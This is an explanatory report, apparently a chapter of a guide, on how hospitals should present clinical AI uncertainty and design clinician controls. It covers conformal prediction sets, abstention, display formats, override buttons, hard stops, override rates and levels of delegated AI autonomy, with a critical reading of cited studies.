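
Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible diagnoses and controls how often the set omits the right one. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives the standard procedure. The developers hold back some cases with known diagnoses that they did not use to train the model. For each case, they calculate:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis

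A case scores 0.1 if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, and higher scores mean worse predictions. The developers sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here n is the number of cases and α is the error rate they will accept. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

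For a new patient, the software scores each diagnosis as if it were correct and returns every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.78 and the patient is breathless, the software returns every diagnosis that scores 0.78 or less.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
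| Flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.13 | 0.87 | No |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 held-out cases. The score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the true diagnosis.

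The guarantee is an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set containing diseases B and D at 95 per cent confidence, and interprets this as a 95 per cent probability that the patient has one of the two. A doctor could easily take that figure as guaranteed for the patient in front of them, but it is not. Suppose a system with a 90 per cent guarantee includes the right diagnosis for 92 per cent of patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, and for 82 per cent of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 82, or 90 per cent, so the guarantee is met even though the error rate is 18 per cent in the smaller group and 8 per cent in the larger one.

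Developers can reduce this problem by calculating a separate cut-off for each group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites work on skin images in which separate cut-offs kept coverage steady across demographic groups. This method requires enough held-out cases from each group.

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its set of possible answers will include the correct one (its coverage), but only on average over all the held-out samples the developers might have drawn. A hospital normally uses just one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage can fall short of the target when that sample is small. In a test on images of colon tissue with a 90 per cent target, 19 per cent of samples with ten cases produced coverage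 below 85 per cent.

That result is close to what theory predicts. With ten cases, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85 per cent if all ten are in the lowest 85 per cent of possible scores, and the probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. With 99 cases, the probability of coverage below 85 per cent is about 6 per cent. The experiment had no such shortfalls with 200 cases.

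The standard method also treats every omission as equally serious. The set for the breathless patient leaves out a blood clot in the lung, which a doctor may need to rule out even at a 5 per cent probability because it can kill. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a version that limits severe errors. It met the standard of proof for a 5 per cent limit in two of three imaging tasks, but did not meet it for a 1 per cent limit in any. The tasks had too few severe cases to prove the 1 per cent limit even if the system had made no errors. As a rough guide, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 severe cases without an error.

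A set's usefulness depends partly on its length. In the cancer-classification tests of *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right label in 79.7 per cent of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. One breast cancer patient's set showed that the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, was uncertain and needed further testing. But a set that listed every diagnosis would always contain the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

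A prediction set may be short simply because its coverage target is low. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, most sets for skin lesions had only one or two labels, but the target was 80 per cent coverage, which allows one set in five to omit the correct label.

A set can contain two opposite answers, such as "will respond to treatment" and "will not respond". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer, advises clinicians to take this as a sign that the measurements aren't enough to predict the response, and to monitor the patient more closely or order another test while leaving the treatment unchanged for now. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions with sets. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment accepted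 most of the wrong diagnoses that appeared at the top of a list of five.

### When the system gives no answer

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can make software abstain when its confidence is low. They can also use a method called learning to defer, which uses past cases to work out when clinicians are likely to be more accurate than the AI. But a case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for the doctor, and then passing it on doesn't help.

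Google DeepMind (2023) presented an early system of this kind, CoDoC, which learns whether to accept an AI's reading of a scan or leave the scan to the usual clinical process. In a hypothetical setting using UK breast screening records, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbiter, at the same false-negative rate. Calculations from stored decisions generally assume that clinicians will judge a case the same way whether the AI has declined it or there is no AI.

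In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

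| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Before they could continue, the clinicians in this group had to confirm that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. Some may still have taken the lack of a heart failure prediction as evidence against heart failure, particularly when the screen showed pneumonia as likely.

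The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system would show some wrong predictions, so the experiment probably overstates how well abstention works.

On the ward, "no estimate" must look different from "low risk". The message could also list what the system has not assessed, for example "Heart failure not assessed: check for it as usual". A hospital would have to test whether this wording prevents missed treatments.

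### What different formats do

The table shows ways the ward tool could express its uncertainty and, for each format, a misreading to look for in testing. The interval is invented.

| Format | Example | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Risk of deterioration 21% | The figure is exact |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 patients with readings like these, about 21 deteriorate | The 100 patients are alike in every way |
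| Interval | Risk between 15 and 29% | The range allows for faulty measurements |
| Category | Medium risk | Everyone means the same thing by "medium" |
| Set of diagnoses | Pneumonia or heart failure | The doctor can rule out everything else |
| Missing-data warning | Lactate result is 9 hours old | All the other inputs are sound |

Some evidence supports natural frequencies, which give a risk as a count of people. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin-cancer screening experiment in which this format helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and made them less likely to favour advice that confirmed their own view. In that experiment, reported in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants were right in 53 per cent of cases alone and 67 per cent with AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They also still over-relied on the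 AI, improving on cases it got right and doing worse on those it got wrong.

Showing a system's uncertainty alongside its prediction may improve accuracy little more than showing the prediction alone. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), which used tasks such as judging credit applications, most of the gain in accuracy came from showing the prediction. Adding its uncertainty produced a small gain that was barely significant (p = 0.049). But people's confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

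*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, describes only two studies that tested displaying the system's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system was highly certain. The review also cites a study in which people agreed with the AI more when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information. A category paired with an instruction, such as "high risk: call the doctor", may therefore persuade more than the number it is based on.

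Clinicians can often act on a missing-data warning. Suppose a new lactate result replaced the ward patient's old one, and it was high and added 0.8 to the log-odds. The estimate would rise from 21 to 44 per cent. If the display reads "Estimate 21 per cent; a new lactate result could change it substantially", the doctor can see which test to order. An interval of 15 to 29 per cent would not show this, and in this case the patient's true risk could lie well outside it.

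### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

Vendors often quote one accuracy figure for the whole system. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared such a figure with information about the case at hand. They recruited 272 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, for a task unrelated to medicine. Participants used details such as a person's age, education and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $80,000. They did this 40 times, and the AI was wrong eight times.

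| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, getting about 33 cases right instead of 31. This makes sense because an overall figure is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone pick out the eight wrong answers. An overall figure may not increase trust much either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that average trust in the strep-throat experiment was 4.65 for the display with the AI's performance figures and 4.95 for the familiar scoring rule, even though the AI's advice was always correct.

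Figures for the individual case can mislead too. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that half came with low figures and half with high ones. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw a low figure had about 40 per cent lower odds of following the wrong answer. With a high figure, the odds were 2.8 times as great if it was the AI's confidence score and 1.9 times as great if it was the AI's accuracy for similar people.

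*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to recommend similar-case figures for physicians, describing them as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The earlier results support a weaker claim. In those cases, similar-case figures did less harm than confidence scores, though the difference was not significant, and people followed the AI more often with similar-case figures than with no figure. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, whereas a nurse may never find out whether an alert was correct.

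The second layer of the ward alert shows an estimated risk of 21 per cent for this patient and notes that about 3 in 10 alerts are correct. A tired doctor may wonder which number to use. The 3 in 10 is an average over all alerts. If the hospital's check shows that the risk estimates are well calibrated, the display should keep the patient's own figure and move the average to the full record and staff training.

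Accuracy on similar alerts is harder to provide because the hospital may have few of them. If nine of the last 50 were correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 31 per cent.

### A language model's stated confidence

A language model generates a statement such as "90 per cent confident" as text, like the rest of its answer. This process does not ensure that nine in ten such answers are right. LaRocco and colleagues cite 2024 research that found these models overconfident.

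Fluent prose can sound certain even without a confidence score. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described answers that seemed very certain and whose limits became clear only when the user challenged them. Most felt less uncertain after using a model, mainly because it confirmed what they already thought, and one mentioned "a false sense of security".

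Developers can also measure confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by using the probabilities that the model calculates for each word. However, agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and a model that has learned an error will repeat it every time.

In recent tests, models that interpret medical images could handle about a third of radiology cases alone, but almost no pathology cases, when they had a well-calibrated confidence score and a 20 per cent error rate was tolerated. How developers measured confidence mattered more than which model they used. One error in five would be far too many for most clinical purposes, so even the radiology result supports using the score to sort cases, with a clinician checking them.

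A hospital can test a vendor's confidence label on a few hundred questions that its specialists have already answered. If answers labelled "90 per cent" are right only 70 per cent of the time, the product should not display the label.

### One format or several

There is little evidence that different users need different formats. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* notes that people vary in how well they understand statistics, which makes probabilities and intervals hard to communicate. This is a good reason to test a display with staff who are less comfortable with numbers, but it doesn't show which format would suit them.

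The evidence on role and experience comes mostly from exploratory comparisons by Jabbour and colleagues. Seeing wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians. Withholding the predictions restored 13 points for the first group but only 2 for physicians. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups.

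Previous use of decision-support tools may matter more. When the system abstained, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Still, the pattern is a reason to have new staff practise responding to abstention messages.

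In the scoping review's other study of certainty, an explanation helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help non-experts. This is evidence about who can use the accompanying detail, and is of little help in choosing between "21 per cent" and "about 21 in 100". Time pressure is a larger gap, since none of these results shows which format a nurse can understand in a few seconds at night.

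For now, a hospital has little reason to show nurses a colour and doctors a percentage. Both should see the same estimate in the same words, even if the doctor's screen adds more detail, because the nurse will often have to describe the alert to the doctor over the phone. The project team can test the display by showing it to a few nurses and doctors for five seconds, then asking each of them what it means and what they would do next.

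## Building override and other means of control

A nurse who understands the ward alert may still disagree with it because she has just seen the patient and knows about the painful rib. The hospital has to give her a way to act on that judgement. The controls it chooses also determine how much time a disagreement takes her and what the hospital can learn from it.

### From ignoring an alert to switching it off

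The table lists seven controls, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Control | On the ward | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The nurse carries on without touching the alert | Nothing, because a considered refusal looks the same as an unread alert |
| Dismiss | She closes it | Who closed it and when |
| Dismiss with a reason | She closes it and selects "harmless cause found" | Why, if the reason is true |
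| Edit | She corrects a mistyped breathing rate, or changes "repeat now" to "repeat in 30 minutes" | Which part was wrong |
| Ask for a second opinion | She sends the alert to the junior doctor with a question | Where staff are unsure |
| Undo | The doctor cancels a blood test that the system ordered | Which actions staff reverse |
| Switch off | The specialist stops the alerts for a dying patient who is receiving only comfort care | Which patients the tool does not suit |

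Designers often leave out an option to edit suggestions. If the software offers only "accept" and "dismiss", a doctor who agrees with a drug but not its dose has to reject the whole suggestion, and the log records a disagreement even though the doctor mostly agreed.

A second opinion is most useful when the colleague forms it independently. A doctor who receives only the forwarded alert sees the same 21 per cent and the same reasons as the nurse, and may make the same mistake. The message should therefore include what the nurse saw at the bedside.

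Users should also be able to undo their own mistakes, such as dismissing an alert for the wrong patient. Switching alerts off is riskier, because the next shift may assume that no alerts means no problems. The screen should show that alerts are off, and they should come back on at a set time unless someone chooses to keep them off.

Postponing an alert may not save staff any time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff who postponed a reminder about smoking spent as long on it as those who completed it, partly because the reminder came back. The paper suggests longer intervals between reminders, or a limit of two or three per visit. A fixed limit would be dangerous for alerts about deterioration, so a postponed ward alert should return early if the patient's measurements get worse.

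### Passive displays, interruptions and stops

Software can present the same warning more or less forcefully. In the penicillin example, a passive display shows the allergy beside the drug's name, and the doctor can carry on without responding. An interruptive alert covers the screen until the doctor closes it. A soft stop requires the doctor to do something more, usually give a reason, before the order goes through. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the action or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it.

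Some papers use these terms differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes a soft stop as one the prescriber can close without deciding anything, and a hard stop as one that only requires a response. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* defines a soft stop as one that requires a reason. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to demonstrate what happens when a doctor refuses.

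Some controls fall between an alert that clinicians can freely dismiss and a hard stop. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a system at a Japanese university hospital that required a password to override an alert. Some hospitals go beyond a hard stop and delete the option from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of such deletions, and all three reported fewer laboratory tests and lower spending. But a doctor who needs a deleted test has no alert to override, and the hospital may never learn that anyone wanted the test.

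More forceful alerts are not reliably more effective. In the smoking study, staff responded much more often to interruptive reminders than to non-interruptive ones. But *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) found no such benefit for warnings against prescribing common anti-inflammatory painkillers with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The trial randomised 1,963 clinicians to the commercial system's passive alert or a new one that required a response. Clinicians gave up the order after 28 per cent of the passive alerts and 25 per cent of those requiring a response, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An interruption can help someone who has forgotten something, but a prescriber who has already decided may just click through it.

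### The hard-stop trial

The same research group also tested something close to a hard stop for warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. It began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals and randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians. In the control group, pharmacists continued their existing practice of phoning the prescriber about the risk. In the other group, the computer refused the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

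Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy. The software also accepted one reason without a call, which was that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular pneumonia. The alert's text mentioned only the pharmacy, and clinicians used the other option for just seven alerts.

The block changed prescribing substantially. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 per cent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of 148 occasions in the control group. The block stopped 111 orders, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. The ten-minute limit may overstate the block's effect, because a pharmacist's phone call could have come later than that. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

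The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, and four of these patients (one in 13) did not get a drug they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by one day and the other by three. The researchers searched the records and found no infection or clot that these delays could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the control group, because it was so sure the block would work.

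Strom and Schinnar say that the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed how many patients on both drugs went on to bleed. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call, according to Penn Medicine, which runs them. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, but blocking the combination was still wrong for some patients.

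Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should keep hard stops for situations with no acceptable alternative, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hard stops may also be easier to accept when they are rare. TechTarget's report on the review by Powers and colleagues mentions a study whose participants probably accepted the hard stops because they seldom saw one.

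Weaker alerts can have unintended effects too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, but one reported more wound infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery.

The ward tool is a poor candidate for a hard stop. If the software locked a patient's record until the nurse had phoned a doctor, it would do so 95 times for patients who were not deteriorating. A hard stop makes more sense when the system is almost always right and a delay does little harm, and even then it needs a quick override that the alert explains.

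### Why an override rate means little alone

A high override rate can be appropriate, although managers often treat it as a sign that staff are careless or the tool is useless. On the ward, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would override the 95 false alerts out of 135, or 70 per cent. Staff who dismissed 95 alerts at random, without reading them, would have the same rate, but on average 28 of those alerts would be for patients who needed help. The ideal rate also depends on the tool's positive predictive value. If a new version had a value of 50 per cent, staff who judged correctly would override half its alerts, so a hospital can't use another product's target.

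Someone has to check patients' records to find out whether overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, most of which included such checks. Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts on average, and reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

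Two types of alert can have similar override rates but very different shares of appropriate overrides. In one study of outpatient prescribing, clinicians overrode 77 per cent of drug-allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. A dashboard showing only override rates would have made the two types of alert look equally good.

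Some of the variation between studies may come from the reviewers. In two studies done in intensive-care units at about the same time, clinicians overrode roughly nine in ten drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82 per cent of these overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but the criteria differed between studies. Inappropriate overrides seem to affect patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm from drugs after such overrides, and all five found more of it.

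The word "override" needs a definition, because two hospitals with identical prescribing could publish quite different override rates depending on what they count. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians changed an order after an alert and then prescribed the original again. The researchers had not counted this as an override in an earlier study, but this time they did if the same prescription returned within 48 hours. The warfarin trial looked only at the first ten minutes after an alert.

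Override rates for medication alerts have remained high. In 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cited rates that can exceed 90 per cent. Comparable figures for AI alerts in everyday use are scarce, and the best-known one does not measure what clinicians did.

### The 2025 transparency study

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that clinicians overrode 73.9 per cent of AI diagnoses with minimal transparency, 49.3 per cent with moderate transparency and 14.9 per cent with the highest level. They interpret this as evidence that better explanations increase clinicians' trust.

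However, no clinician in the study accepted or overrode anything. The researchers took 6,689 cases of heart and circulatory disease from the records of a Boston hospital and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write a diagnosis for each. The model also rated its own confidence and its own transparency, by which the paper means how clearly it could explain that diagnosis. A formula then decided whether to override it:

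score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

Confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. Similarity measures how closely the AI's diagnosis matches the one the hospital's doctors recorded. Length is 1 if the diagnosis has between 30 and 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. The diagnosis counts as overridden if its score falls below a threshold. The three weights and the threshold depend on the transparency rating the model gives its own explanation, so the same diagnosis can be overridden at one rating and not at another. The table shows this for an invented diagnosis with confidence 0.75, similarity 0.3 and length 1.

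| Self-rated transparency | Calculation | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.665 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.640 | 0.65 | Overridden |
| Low | 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.550 | 0.70 | Overridden |

The researchers thus built part of the link between transparency and overrides into the formula. They also report that their framework cut the override rate from 87.64 to 33.29 per cent, but they achieved this by adjusting the formula and its settings.

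The remaining link isn't shown to be causal either. The model's transparency ratings tended to be high for patients with clear findings, who are easier to diagnose. The top level also mixes transparency with high confidence. Among diagnoses with a stated confidence of 80 to 89 per cent, the override rate falls only from 55 per cent at the lowest level of transparency to 42 per cent at the highest.

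Some of the paper's counts don't match its percentages. For minimal transparency, the text reports 99 overrides out of 157 as 73.9 per cent, but this is 63 per cent. A table gives 116 out of 157, which is 73.9 per cent, so the mistake is probably in the text. For the most confident diagnoses, the paper reports 390 overrides out of 2,298 as 1.7 per cent, but this is 17 per cent. A count of 39 would give 1.7 per cent and fits the total number of overrides much better.

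A hospital couldn't use this formula on a new patient, because calculating the similarity requires the doctors' diagnosis. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula with real physicians' overrides. Until someone does, the study doesn't show how explanations affect clinicians. Even if real overrides fell, over-reliance on the AI might explain some of the drop.

### Asking for a reason

Clinicians who dismiss an alert can choose from a short list of reasons in seconds, and the hospital can count the responses, but a busy person may choose whichever reason comes first. Free text can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but someone has to read it, and many people leave the box empty. Several of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed recorded "other" with no text.

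The most common reasons for overrides in that review were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. When a clinician promises monitoring, the hospital can check later whether anyone ordered it. Less common reasons involved system faults that training prescribers would not correct, such as an out-of-date medication list or a prescription that the software had misread.

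For the ward tool, a list of four override reasons and a text box would probably be enough. The project team should choose reasons that each help somebody fix a specific problem.

| Reason | Who should receive it | What they might change |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement wrong or out of date | The staff who maintain monitors and data links | The faulty equipment or link |
| Harmless cause found at the bedside | The team that maintains the model | The alert threshold or the inputs |
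| Already being treated | The team that maintains the alert | How soon the alert repeats during treatment |
| Alert unsuitable for this patient | The committee responsible for the alert | Which patients the tool monitors |
| Something else (optional text) | A named person who reads the entries each month | The list itself |

A clinician's reason for an override should also change what the next user sees. If a doctor overrides a penicillin allergy warning because the patient took the drug last year without trouble, the software can offer to correct the allergy record so that colleagues do not get the same false warning.

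Many hospitals have no way of getting clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts to the people who could act on them. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 participants commented on how well their own hospital's alerts worked. Eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, but none offered evidence. One complained that alerts were "hard to take out after we put in". A committee that finds alerts too difficult to remove can make little use of the reasons for overriding them.

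Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) recommends that a committee drawn from several professions assess each proposed alert, review it after one, three and six months, and interview clinicians as well as count overrides. Someone should then tell the ward what changed, because staff who enter the same complaint for a year without a response will probably stop reporting it.

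### A right that is hard to use

An override button does not help much if pressing it causes trouble for the clinician. Strom and Schinnar count 1,971 clinicians in the warfarin trial, of whom 1,872 were resident physicians, who are still in training. To get past the block, most of them would have had to phone a pharmacist and claim an urgent need. Strom and Schinnar don't mention whether anyone held back from calling, but a new doctor might understandably prefer to wait for a senior colleague to decide in the morning.

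The ward nurse has a similar problem. If she dismisses an alert and the patient deteriorates, her name is in the log. If she calls the doctor for a painful rib, the worst she can expect is an irritated reply. She may well call every time, even when she thinks the alert is wrong, and the hospital's own disciplinary habits will have caused this over-reliance. Hierarchy was a problem for the Singapore nurses and clinicians too. A written policy can help if it allows a nurse who has examined the patient to dismiss the alert, and commits seniors to backing her if she recorded what she found. Managers should not rank individuals by override rate, since the easiest way to improve their ranking would be to agree with the software.

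Workload has much the same effect as hierarchy. If staff spend 20 seconds giving a reason for dismissing each of the ward's 95 false alerts, the task takes about 32 minutes in total. If each override needed a three-minute phone call, it would take nearly five hours. Requiring one click to accept and a phone call to refuse steers people towards acceptance, even if they are told on every screen that the decision is theirs. Making refusal easier than acceptance encourages dismissal. The two choices should therefore take about equal effort unless one mistake is clearly worse than the other, as with a drug that could kill the patient.

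### Systems that prepare or carry out orders

All the controls discussed so far are meant for software that advises a person, who then acts. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which clinicians keep all decision-making authority. But newer systems can draft orders, write to patients and start a series of steps.

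*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts such systems into five levels. The ward examples in the table are invented and concern the patient whose lactate result was nine hours old.

| Level | On the ward | What override means |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The system displays the old result and its age | Disregarding the information |
| A1: advisory decision support | It recommends a new test | Rejecting the advice |
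| A2: human-confirmed execution | It fills in the order, which waits for the doctor's approval | Changing the draft or declining to approve it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | It orders the test itself, within limits the hospital has set | Cancelling the order or withdrawing the permission |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | It decides which tests to repeat and when, and revises the plan as results arrive | Stopping the process and taking over |

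The level applies to one action in one workflow, so a product can have several levels. It might order blood tests itself (A3) but only recommend drugs (A1). A buyer should therefore ask for the level of each action.

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the system begins to prepare orders that are ready to run, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of each case before release. At A3, that approval is no longer required. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places its critical transition at the point where the system moves from advising to carrying out delegated tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing one.

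A hospital can cross the second boundary without noticing. If a doctor has two minutes to review 20 drafted orders and an "approve all" button, the doctor can spend only six seconds on each order. The hospital may call this A2, but the approval is hardly informed. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, says in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that "human-in-the-loop" is widely endorsed but poorly defined. A usable definition would have to include how many items one person can read and approve in an hour.

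*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an agent that prepares only low-risk, routine work for review and deliberately slows the clinician down at high-risk steps. This would save the clinician's attention for the orders that need it, provided the software judges their risk correctly.

Liu and Liu illustrate their levels with existing systems and hypothetical cases, and they acknowledge that these examples do not show that delegated action is safe. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital can decide that A1 is right for a task and stay at that level.

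### Override when no one approves each action

At A3, the system acts without waiting for the clinician's answer, so the clinician has no proposal to reject. Control has to come from limits set beforehand, a chance to interrupt, and the ability to undo the result.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends that hospitals define which actions the software may take automatically, which need confirmation and which it must pass to someone more senior, according to the harm an error could do. For example, the software could monitor laboratory values or spot a missing test automatically. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, an AI system's authority should depend on evidence and can be reduced if performance or risk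 changes. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should grow as systems become more autonomous, so each hospital has to settle the details.

A clinician can interrupt an action only if they know about it in time. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse welcomed software that coordinated the next steps, but still wanted to know what it had done. One design announces each action and carries it out after a delay, such as 15 minutes, unless someone cancels it. This safeguard can fail because a junior doctor may spend those 15 minutes with another patient, and the system will treat the lack of a response as approval. For anything that could seriously harm the patient, the software should act only after a clinician approves.

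Not every action can be undone. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that a system's autonomy should depend on whether staff could recover from its failures, even if it has proved competent. They wrote about machines that physically move or treat patients, but their criteria also work for clinical orders. Staff must be able to detect the failure, interrupt the action, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and the possible damage must have a limit.

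A lactate test is a reasonable candidate for A3. The nurse sees the request and can cancel it before taking the blood, and the worst result of an unnecessary test is an unnecessary blood draw. An automatic dose of a blood thinner should stay at A2 or below, even if the system's record is excellent, because nobody may notice an error until the patient bleeds. By then the drug is already in the body, and the damage could be fatal.

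The system can also reduce its own authority. Liu and Liu's five-level scheme includes controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions for it are no longer met. For example, if the ward patient is unlike anyone in the training data, the software could return from A3 to A2 and ask the doctor to approve the test.

Switching off an active system needs more preparation than dismissing an alert, because the system may be partway through a task. If it has stopped one antibiotic but not yet ordered the replacement, an immediate shutdown leaves the patient with neither. The off switch should produce a list of unfinished steps for a named person to complete, and the ward needs enough staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

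Override rates are even harder to interpret at this level. If staff cancel only two in 100 automatic orders, the orders may be good, or nobody may be looking at them. The hospital can find out only by reviewing a sample of the orders that staff didn't cancel.

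## What the law requires to be shown and left to the clinician

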